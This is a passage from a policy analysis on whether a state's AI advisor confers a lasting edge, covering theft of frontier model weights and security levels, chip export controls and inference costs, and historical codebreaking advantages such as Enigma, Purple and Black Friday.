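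The researchers included a method if they found evidence of its use in the real world, or if enough of the experts vouched for it. The methods exploit faulty software, stolen passwords, dishonest staff, compromised suppliers and weak physical security. Blocking one route does little to block the others, so a company can fix every known flaw in its software and still lose a model through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. Extra copies are a particular worry for an advisor because its weights may be on a government's cloud as well as the developer's.

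RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same classes to the theft of techniques, which can leak in a conversation.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it | A measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Access controls on sensitive files |
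| Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
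| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | Stored weights have no connection to outside networks |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they reserve the largest kind for a handful of targets. A rival would use one of these to steal a frontier model's weights only if it ranked them above almost every other intelligence target. Its leaders might well rank them that high if they believed an opponent was using AI to outguess them.

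### What the experts' scores mean

The experts also scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he never reaches them, so the scores don't give the chance of a theft. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers used their judgement to combine the answers, because many were too imprecise to average.

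The chance of a complete theft can differ greatly from the chance that any one step succeeds. If a thief needs four steps to work in a row, and each has a 70% chance, he gets the weights only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). But if a state made ten independent attempts with those odds, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts on the same company aren't independent, because a company that catches one intruder will look for others, so the true figure would be lower, though we can't tell from RAND's scores how much lower.

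The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but disagreed deeply about states. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen or fewer. Averaging such views would give a poorly supported estimate of the probability of state theft.

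RAND itself concluded more firmly that in 2024 nobody could reach SL5, and that standard products and practices couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Developers had promised much less than SL5. Nevo reports in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or disloyal employees. OpenAI's plan included no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

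Nevo also argues that if American security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. He was the RAND study's first author, so his view isn't independent of it. Both companies may have changed their plans since he wrote, and either may be better protected than its public promises suggest.

### The plan for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, sets out the parts that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A developer that had done this work should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to following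 it.

Under the draft standard, the most important models would stay on a network with no outside connections. The network would hold their weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility and running only software the developer has tested and signed. The rooms would have no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. At least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

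Some of this doesn't exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if a spy controls the computer around them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection. Designing better ones takes years. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help. They aren't sure anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, and if nobody can, training a model across several distant sites may become impractical. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars.

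The isolated network also makes it hard to sell the model over the internet. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best models internally than from serving customers. The same design would suit a model that secretly advises one cabinet. But if the developer also sold that model to the public, it would need copies outside the isolated network, and spies would target those copies.

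### How a slow connection protects a large file

Weights are very large files, while the text a model writes is small. The draft's last line of defence relies on this difference, using hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit would hold even if nobody noticed the intruder.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.4 terabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits. At 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, a thief could copy the file in about 31 hours, or over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about 130 days, during which the company could find the thief.

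A cabinet could manage with a far lower limit on outgoing data. A thousand 5,000-token memos a day from its AI advisor, at about four bytes a token, would total only 20 megabytes, which a connection of 2 kilobits (2,000 bits) a second could carry.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 2 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 130 days | 177 years |
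| The same model at half a byte per weight | 350 gigabytes | 8 hours | 32 days | 44 years |
| A small model with 32 billion weights, also compressed | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 36 hours | 2 years |

The second and third rows show how smaller files weaken the defence. Storing each weight less precisely cuts the size of this model by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality. The thief would have to compress the model inside the enclave, where unsigned software isn't supposed to run. But compression might not be necessary, because developers make small versions of their own models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student model scored within about seven points of its larger teacher model on a mathematics contest. A rival might accept a similar loss for a file it could steal in a day and a half.

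Commercial services can't use such tight limits. A service that wrote 350 billion tokens a day would send out 1.4 terabytes of text, as much data as the full model in the table. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and give no figure for the speed. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. That would also make the answers less useful for distillation.

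A limit on outgoing data only has to slow theft enough that stealing the full model takes as long as waiting for an equally good open-weight one. If the open-weight model will appear in six months, a limit of about 0.7 megabits a second is enough.

Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it wouldn't work and would badly disrupt normal use. It doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so the draft also requires guarded rooms and a second person.

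### What thieves are known to have taken

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Those weights spread publicly, but a government that wanted an advantage over its rivals would keep a stolen model to itself.

Most of the other known cases involve secrets of a different kind. Toner (2026), who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, lists several in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner says someone got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. The data included no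 frontier model, but it was larger than many models. Toner thinks the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes and calls stealing them "non-trivial but possible".

The best-known espionage case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026. Toner calls him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Ding took confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Mint reports that he took thousands of pages and gave them to China. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. The stolen trade secrets would not have given China a working model, and Toner says chip designs are of limited use without access to an advanced factory.

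A later case is weaker evidence of espionage. Federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. According to Mint, his lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character and stressed that the charge is illegal recording. Prosecutors haven't charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. If the charge is true, an employee was able to put a microphone in a leading developer's meeting room, but that doesn't show that any state was trying to steal a model.

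The companies expect spies. OpenAI's training describes a stranger who keeps bringing a child to a playground to befriend an employee there and ask about work. It also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Former officials think the government has been slower to respond. They complain that American agencies haven't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

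### Why silence is weak evidence

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and the thief has every reason to keep it secret. If the developer does find out, it may tell only its government. Many of RAND's national security experts knew of attacks by highly capable states and said the vast majority had never become public.

A little arithmetic shows how much to read into the silence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% belief that some state has already stolen a frontier model, and thinks the public would have heard about such a theft one time in five. Having heard nothing, the analyst should lower that belief only to 26%:

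0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 0.26

Reporting rules could make a lack of reported thefts stronger evidence that none has occurred. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that European guidelines give the removal of a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But a company can report only what it has detected, and a report to a regulator needn't reach the public.

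The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Their models still trail American ones by months, and if Anthropic's accusations are right, the companies used thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers. A company with Claude's weights would not have needed those accounts, because it could have generated as many answers as its chips allowed. This makes it unlikely that Chinese companies have been sharing stolen frontier models. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence about an intelligence agency, which might refuse to share a stolen model with companies for fear that their products would reveal the theft.

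A top cyber power that made stealing a frontier model's weights one of its few highest priorities would probably succeed within a few years, as long as developers remain well short of SL5. This judgement rests largely on RAND's account of what such states can do. A weaker state would be much less likely to succeed against a developer at SL3 or SL4. Whether any state has given such a theft that priority is unknown.

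### What the thief would have

A rival that steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of making the model. The 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* estimates that this saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once staff and infrastructure are included. The rival still needs chips to run the model, but it avoids the risks of buying access as a service.

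The rival would also have a copy of its opponent's advisor. In the border crisis, it could ask the stolen model whether a threat to its banks would work, and get some idea of what the lead state's head of government was hearing. The answer would be rough, because the rival wouldn't have the secret files given to the real advisor, but the stolen model would still be a better guide than a different company's model.

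But stealing a model's weights doesn't give the rival the models that come after it. In the earlier example, the lead state finishes model A on 1 January 2026, and its leaders use it from 1 April until they switch to model B on 1 October. Suppose the rival has stolen A by 1 February and takes its usual two months to absorb it. Both governments then start using A on the same day, so the fixed-level lead for that model is zero, and the rival has equal advice for the six months until the switch. It gets the equal of B on 1 April 2027, the same date as without the theft.

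A limit on outgoing data would shrink that gain. If the rival started copying A on 1 January at 1 megabit a second, it would have the whole file on 11 May, and its leaders would be using the model around 11 July. The lead state would stay more than three months ahead.

The rival gains more if it can stay inside the developer's network and take each new model as it appears. RAND notes that most advanced intruders who get into a system go undiscovered for years. A top-priority operation may take years to prepare, but after that the rival would need only the time to copy each model and put it to use. Such access could keep the rolling lag to a few months or less until the developer finds the intruder. The rival would then be left with an ageing copy, and it may have done little to develop a model of its own.

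## Can chip export controls stop a rival from running an advisory model?

A rival that has downloaded or stolen a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. These controls could hold back some uses of AI much more than others, because the number of chips needed varies widely by use.

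Advising a government takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model or serving one to the public. Training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together for months. If a company has ten million customers who each use 100,000 tokens a day, its chips must process a trillion tokens a day. Suppose a government has a thousand analysts, who write for a few thousand officials, and each analyst uses a million tokens a day. That covers about a hundred requests per analyst if the model reads 8,000 tokens of documents and writes 2,000 for each request. Together the analysts use a billion tokens a day, a thousandth of what the company's customers use.

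### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs well only if all its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3 is a demanding test because of its size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files total 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision.

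Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. K3 is too large for one server, but two have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves about 700 for the text the model is working on. *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives a set-up for two such servers.

Older chips can work too. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model was ready for questions eleven minutes after the software started. Renting all 32 chips costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

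### How many chips a thousand analysts need

K3 doesn't use all its weights for every token. Most of them belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model picks 16 of these for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the number of active weights as 104 billion. Each one takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the calculation is:

- 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations per token
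- 208 billion × 1 billion tokens = 2.08 × 10²⁰ operations a day
- 2.08 × 10²⁰ ÷ 86,400 seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

An H200 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so three would be fast enough if they never had to wait. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for weights from memory or results from other chips. So utilisation, the share of the rated speed that does useful work, is well below 100%, and for K3 it varies greatly.

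Lambda, another company that rents out chips, tested K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200s, running 32 requests at a time with new text for each. Lambda measured 1,492 tokens a second in total, or 93 per chip, which is less than 1% of the rated speed.

SemiAnalysis instead replays real coding sessions, in which most of each request repeats text the model has already processed, so the chips can skip much of the work. Its *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports 3,976 tokens a second per chip with well-tuned software. The H200 did far worse in the same kind of test. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T* reports 70 tokens a second per H200, with only about one user at a time. Its *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H200's result partly to the size of the model, but mainly to the lack of software tuned for running K3 on that generation of chips.

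The last column of this table shows the same thousand analysts using 100 times as many tokens, to allow for long reasoning and many agents working in parallel.

| Chip and conditions | Tokens a second per chip | Chips for 1 billion tokens a day | Chips for 100 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 at its full rated speed | 4,800 | 16 | 240 |
| B200, tuned software, mostly repeated text | 3,976 | 16 | 290 |
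| B200, new text | 93 | 128 | 12,400 |
| H200, untuned software, mostly repeated text | 70 | 165 | 16,500 |

In the first two rows, three chips would be fast enough for a billion tokens, but holding the model takes 16. A cabinet's advisor would probably fall between the extremes. The cabinet's analysts would often ask about the same files, which saves computation, but a crisis brings in new documents every hour. Throughput could also exceed the H200 figure, because chips usually process more tokens in total when they serve many people at once.

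If all the analysts worked the same eight hours and no agents ran overnight, the state would need up to three times as many chips, or about 500 H200s in the slowest version. At SemiAnalysis's estimated costs, a billion tokens a day would cost $120 a day on the tuned B200s and $4,850 a day on the H200s. Even the H200 bill would be only $1.8 million a year. With 100 times the tokens, it would be about $177 million, which a large state could afford but many small ones could not.

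### What China has

Researchers often measure computing power in equivalents of one H100 chip. An H200 counts as about one, and a B200 as a little over two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of about 2.7 million for China, based on chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity. The article makes its own estimate of 2.8 million by working backwards from what Chinese AI companies do with their chips, though its author admits to a lot of guessing.

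The most demanding version in the table would take 12,400 B200s, about 1% of that total, and the ordinary version would take about 0.01%. Chinese companies already have uses for these chips, but a government that wanted an advisor could put its own needs first.

China could even manage with only one of its sources of chips:

- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power.
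- **Domestic production.** Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all in Huawei's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).
- **Renting abroad.** *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were available to rent.

Domestic chips are the hardest for Washington to control but the least certain to run K3 well. The vLLM guide covers chips from Nvidia and AMD but not Huawei. Engineers would have to write and tune the software themselves, and SemiAnalysis's H200 results show how much speed they could lose by doing this badly. But even if Huawei's chips ran K3 at a tenth of the H200's speed, about 1,650 H100-equivalents would be enough for a billion tokens a day, and the Inner Mongolia site has nearly fifty times that many.

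### What a smaller rival could gather

A smaller rival does not have millions of chips, but it would need only 16 to 165 to run the ordinary version. Those would fill 2 to 21 servers, and SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that 21 servers would draw about a quarter of a megawatt. They could go in an ordinary government building.

Smugglers already move chips in quantities of this size. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy 165 chips at $80,000 each. C4ADS says the true number of diverted chips is almost certainly higher, and its analysis covers only six months of government records. The total may be much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded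 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

Export controls could still delay a smaller rival. A government with no AI chips might need months to find a smuggler, get the servers delivered and hire people who can run them, which would add to its absorption time for the first model. It could run the next model on the same servers, so the delay would mostly not recur unless models grew much larger. A model ten times the size of K3, with ten times as many active weights, would need about 1,650 H200s to do the same work at the slowest rate in the table. Getting that many would be a serious obstacle for a small country, though not for China.

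Export controls would constrain the smaller rival more if it wanted 100 billion tokens a day. With poor software it would need over 10,000 chips, which are hard to hide and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but tuned software and newer chips would reduce that to about 290. A few good engineers could therefore help it more than thousands of extra chips.

### The rule of November 2026

For years Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting restricted chips in other countries. The Singapore company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that it is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

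The Commerce Department has tried to close this route with a new rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will give certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies, and exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers.

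Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, except for some that American companies send to their own sites. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce issued the rule just as Trump set off for China to meet Xi Jinping, according to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so he may yet use it to bargain with Xi.

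The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. The ordinary advisor needs at most 165 chips, or about 500 if everyone works at once, so a company could rent enough without reaching the threshold. The demanding version's 16,500 H200s would be 22 times the threshold, while 290 tuned B200s would come close to it.

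Other American rules restrict dealings with foreign military and intelligence services, and might forbid renting even a few chips for a rival's cabinet to use. But to comply, the data centre would have to know who its customer really was. A rival might not want to rent anyway, because its secret files would sit on a foreign company's computers. Renting is more useful for work with public sources, or for learning to run the model while the rival waits for its own chips.

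A threshold of 750 chips makes more sense as a limit on training, because it exempts small customers but covers anyone trying to assemble a large cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* mentions that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China, which suggests that Washington was ready to allow the sales. Any large legal sale would supply many times the chips needed to run an advisory model.

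### What the controls do slow

Export controls can still lengthen an advisory lead by slowing the rival's own development. China is short of computing power, which Mertens and colleagues found explains most of the differences between frontier models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the 2026 figure at 4%, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips that year.

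IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. IFP puts the figure at less than 4 times if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's newer chips. The first figure is unrealistic, given how much smuggling Epoch AI found, but the comparison shows that decisions about legal sales matter a great deal.

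Chip shortages have already caused delays. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to answer most of its users' questions. AI research also needs chips for thousands of smaller experiments and for running copies of a model that help with the work, so a developer with fewer chips tries fewer ideas.

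Export controls on China would also affect countries that build no frontier models. If chip shortages hold back Moonshot or DeepSeek, the models that a smaller rival can download will fall further behind. For that rival, the controls could matter more than any difficulty in finding 165 chips of its own.

### Does more computation per question give better advice?

The lead state could also keep an advantage over a rival with the same model if it had enough computing power to run the model for much longer on each question. The advantage would depend on how much the advice improves with more computation.

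On many tests, each additional unit of computation improves accuracy less than the one before. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for an observed pattern in which accuracy rises by about the same number of points each time computation is multiplied by a fixed amount. If each tenfold increase adds 5 points, then 31 times as much computation adds about 7.5 points, and 4 times as much adds 3. Under this pattern, the state with more chips keeps its advantage, but it needs ten times as much computation for every further 5 points.

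*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that extra computation can let a small model beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simple mathematical model in which a system produces several answers and a judge picks among them. More answers kept reducing the error as long as the judge's standard was close to the truth, but the benefit shrank as the task got harder. For a memo about whether to threaten the rival's banks, the judge would be another AI model, whose standard might be far from the truth.

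No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the computation per question and measured the effect on forecasts of world events or on strategic advice. The closest evidence is about judging uncertainty. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted climate scientists' confidence in various statements when allowed different numbers of reasoning tokens. It was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning, 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, 35.7% with 768, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. On a second set of questions, it did worse with any reasoning than with none.

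Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even by 2025 standards, and newer models may benefit more from long reasoning. But the result is consistent with the small forecasting experiment in which GPT-5.4 did no better with about 24 searches per question than with 12.

Running the same model many times and averaging its forecasts has a clearer limit. Suppose that its forecasts miss the right probability by 8 points in the same direction every time, and also vary randomly by about 10 points. The typical error of an average of n forecasts is:

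error = √(8² + 10²/n)

One forecast is typically off by 12.8 points, an average of ten by 8.6, and an average of a hundred by 8.1. Averaging a thousand forecasts instead of a hundred reduces the error by less than a tenth of a point. If the model's systematic error is large, a government with a few hundred chips gets nearly all the benefit of averaging.

Planning could use far more computation. An advisor might consider 20 moves by the lead state, 20 replies by the rival to each, and 20 further moves after each reply, which makes 8,000 sequences. At 10,000 tokens each, they would take 80 million tokens, a small part of the ordinary daily budget. Extending each sequence by one more reply and one more move multiplies the total by 400, to 32 billion tokens. A rival with 165 untuned H200s would need about a month to generate that many, while a state with 16,500 could do it in eight hours. This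 difference could matter in a crisis, but only if the model predicts replies well enough for the later steps to be informative.

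## How long did codebreaking advantages last?

Long before AI, governments could sometimes anticipate a rival's moves by reading its messages. Some of these advantages lasted decades and others little more than a year. The table lists eight well-known cases. Each start date marks when one side could read the other's messages fairly regularly, and the lengths include interruptions.

| Who read what | Start | Main interruptions | End | Length | Why it ended |
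|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Luftwaffe Enigma | January 1940 | Three weeks in May 1940 | May 1945 | 5 years | Germany's defeat |
| Britain: U-boat Enigma | Mid-1941 | 1 February to 13 December 1942, and nine days in March 1943 | May 1945 | 4 years | Germany's defeat |
| United States: Japan's Purple machine | September 1940 | No long ones | August 1945 | 5 years | Japan's defeat |
| Germany: Naval Cypher No. 3 | February 1942 | Mid-December 1942 to February 1943 | 10 June 1943 | 16 months | The British found out |
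| United States and Britain: Soviet military and police ciphers | 1945–46 | — | 1948 | 2–3 years | Soviet changes, probably after a betrayal |
| United States and Britain: Venona | December 1946 | — | 1980 | 33 years | The Americans closed the programme |
| Soviet Union: US Navy messages, through the Walker ring | Late 1967 | — | May 1985 | 17 years | Walker's former wife told the FBI |
| United States and West Germany: Crypto AG's customers | June 1970 | — | 2018 | 48 years | The CIA gave up the company |

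The start dates are partly a matter of choice. Polish mathematicians first solved a military version of Enigma in 1932 and gave Britain their methods in July 1939. Counting from 1932 would add seven years to the duration in the first row.

### Two navies reading each other's messages

Enigma was a German cipher machine that replaced each letter of a message with another, using rotors that turned as the operator typed. The sender and receiver had to use the same settings, known as the key, and most of these changed every day. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, knew exactly how the machine worked, but it still had to find a new key each day for every German network it wanted to read.

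The British had relied on the Germans enciphering part of each message twice. When the Germans stopped doing this on 1 May 1940, Bletchley lost the German air force's main key. It recovered the key on 22 May and then read it almost every day until the end of the war.

The loss of the U-boat key was much more serious. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. This raised the number of starting positions for any given choice of rotors from 17,576 to 456,976, so a search would have taken Bletchley's machines 26 times as long. The German navy made the change to improve security, not because it had discovered that the British were reading its messages.

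Bletchley could not read the U-boats' messages again until 13 December. On 30 October British sailors had boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, and brought out two signal books before it went down with two of the sailors still inside. One of the books was for short weather reports, which the U-boats sent with the fourth rotor in a position that made the machine work like the older three-rotor machine. Bletchley could often guess what a weather report contained and used these guesses to find the settings of three rotors, which left only 26 positions to test for the fourth.

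Meanwhile, the German navy's codebreakers were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which British, American and Canadian ships used for Atlantic convoys. From February 1942 they read up to 80% of the messages they intercepted, though by the usual estimate they read only about a tenth in time to act on. For most of that year, Germany could read messages about the convoys while Britain couldn't read the U-boats' orders. Sinkings rose steeply, but codes were only one reason, since many of the ships lost that spring were sailing alone off the American coast.

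A change to the convoy cipher shut the Germans out from December 1942 until February 1943. From then until June, each navy read the other's messages. The British realised the Germans were reading theirs because some of the U-boat orders they read could only have been based on convoy messages, and they brought in a new cipher on 10 June. Two states can have a codebreaking advantage over each other at the same time, but only one can have the better AI advisor.

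### The warning that Japan received

Purple was the American name for a cipher machine that Japan's Foreign Ministry gave to its most important embassies in the late 1930s. *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor*, an American official history, dates the solution of Japan's best diplomatic systems to the autumn of 1940. The Americans gave Britain a copy of the Purple machine. *Did the German codebreakers solve the Japanese Purple cipher machine?* (2016) reports that Russian historians claim Soviet codebreakers solved Purple too.

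On 3 May 1941 Japan's ambassador in Berlin, Hiroshi Oshima, told Tokyo that German intelligence was fairly sure the Americans were reading the messages of the Japanese embassy in Washington. Tokyo asked its ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, whether he suspected anything. He replied that everyone who handled the codes took the strictest precautions. Tokyo asked the Germans for evidence, but they refused to name their source. On 20 May Nomura reported that the Americans were indeed reading some Japanese codes, though he didn't know which. American codebreakers intercepted and translated much of this exchange, but they lacked the last two-thirds of Oshima's warning. The Foreign Ministry went on using Purple until the end of the war.

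In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama cites testimony that Japan's foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, knew about the codebreaking. In July Matsuoka nevertheless sent embassies abroad an enciphered version of Japan's new secret policy. Moriyama wonders whether Matsuoka wanted the British and Americans to read it, but admits that this takes some imagination.

Having the messages didn't guarantee that Washington understood them. On 1 July Matsuoka sent Berlin a telegram in English, so nobody could have mistranslated it. According to Moriyama, Matsuoka was making excuses for not joining Germany's war against the Soviet Union. The US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, took the telegram as proof that Tokyo and Berlin were working together to fool the Americans. A telegram in August accused Germany of starting that war at a bad time for Japan, but Stimson again saw only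 Japanese deceit. Moriyama thinks such readings helped prevent a proposed meeting between Japan's prime minister and President Roosevelt. But Stimson had other reasons for distrust, since Japan had just moved troops into southern Indochina.

An earlier success had been much simpler to use. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's instructions during negotiations over the size of Japan's fleet. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage in large warships and settled for 60%. The conference lasted only a few months, but the treaty limited Japan's navy for more than a decade. A lead in AI advice might also be most valuable during a few weeks of bargaining, if the AI can answer a narrow question such as how far the other side will give way.

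Reading Purple also helped the Americans against Germany. *Baron Oshima's Contributions* describes how Oshima, who had good access to Hitler, sent home detailed reports from which the Americans learned a great deal about the war in Europe. Purple gave no warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, however, because Japan's Foreign Ministry didn't know the military's plans.

### Black Friday

After World War II, American and British codebreakers turned to the Soviet Union. According to *The Korean War* (2005), the Americans learned to read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, but in 1948 they lost access to all those cipher systems, a loss the codebreakers called Black Friday.

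The sources disagree about when it happened:

- *Cold War I*, part of an official history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives 25 August 1948, when the chief of the Soviet general staff ordered many of his units to send encrypted messages only by landline. That was a Wednesday.
- Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, from a private researcher's website, describes a single coordinated change on 29 October 1948, which was at least a Friday.
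- Benson (1995), an NSA security officer, has a chapter heading that puts it on 20 December 1949, a Tuesday.

*The Korean War* dates the losses to several months of 1948 and places none of them at the end of a week. That fits the account in *Cold War I*, in which radio links went silent one by one and came back with new systems. "Black Friday" is probably best understood as a name for those months.

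The cause is also uncertain. NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995) records that American officials first suspected a normal improvement in Soviet security but later thought espionage much more likely. The main suspect is William Weisband, a linguist at the Army Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in 1934. *Cold War I* calls him "a very likely contributor", and *Days of Bourbon*, another NSA history, says only "probably". Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The Soviets could also have learned of their weaknesses from captured German codebreakers, or from Kim Philby and other spies in the British government.

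Switching from radio to cable was easier for the Soviet army than it would have been for a navy at war, since a submarine in the Atlantic had to use radio. By 1948 the army's divisions had settled into garrisons across Europe, where they could use cables that the Americans couldn't easily tap.

The Americans turned to the telegrams that Soviet ministries and factories still sent unencrypted. The two American codebreaking agencies more than doubled their Russian-language staff in 1948. But ten years later an official panel, the Baker committee, advised against basing national strategy on the hope of reading high-level Soviet codes.

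### Messages that stayed readable

Venona, the American effort to read telegrams between Moscow and its intelligence officers abroad, continued after Black Friday because it worked on messages already collected. It grew out of a small programme that began on 1 February 1943, according to the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History.

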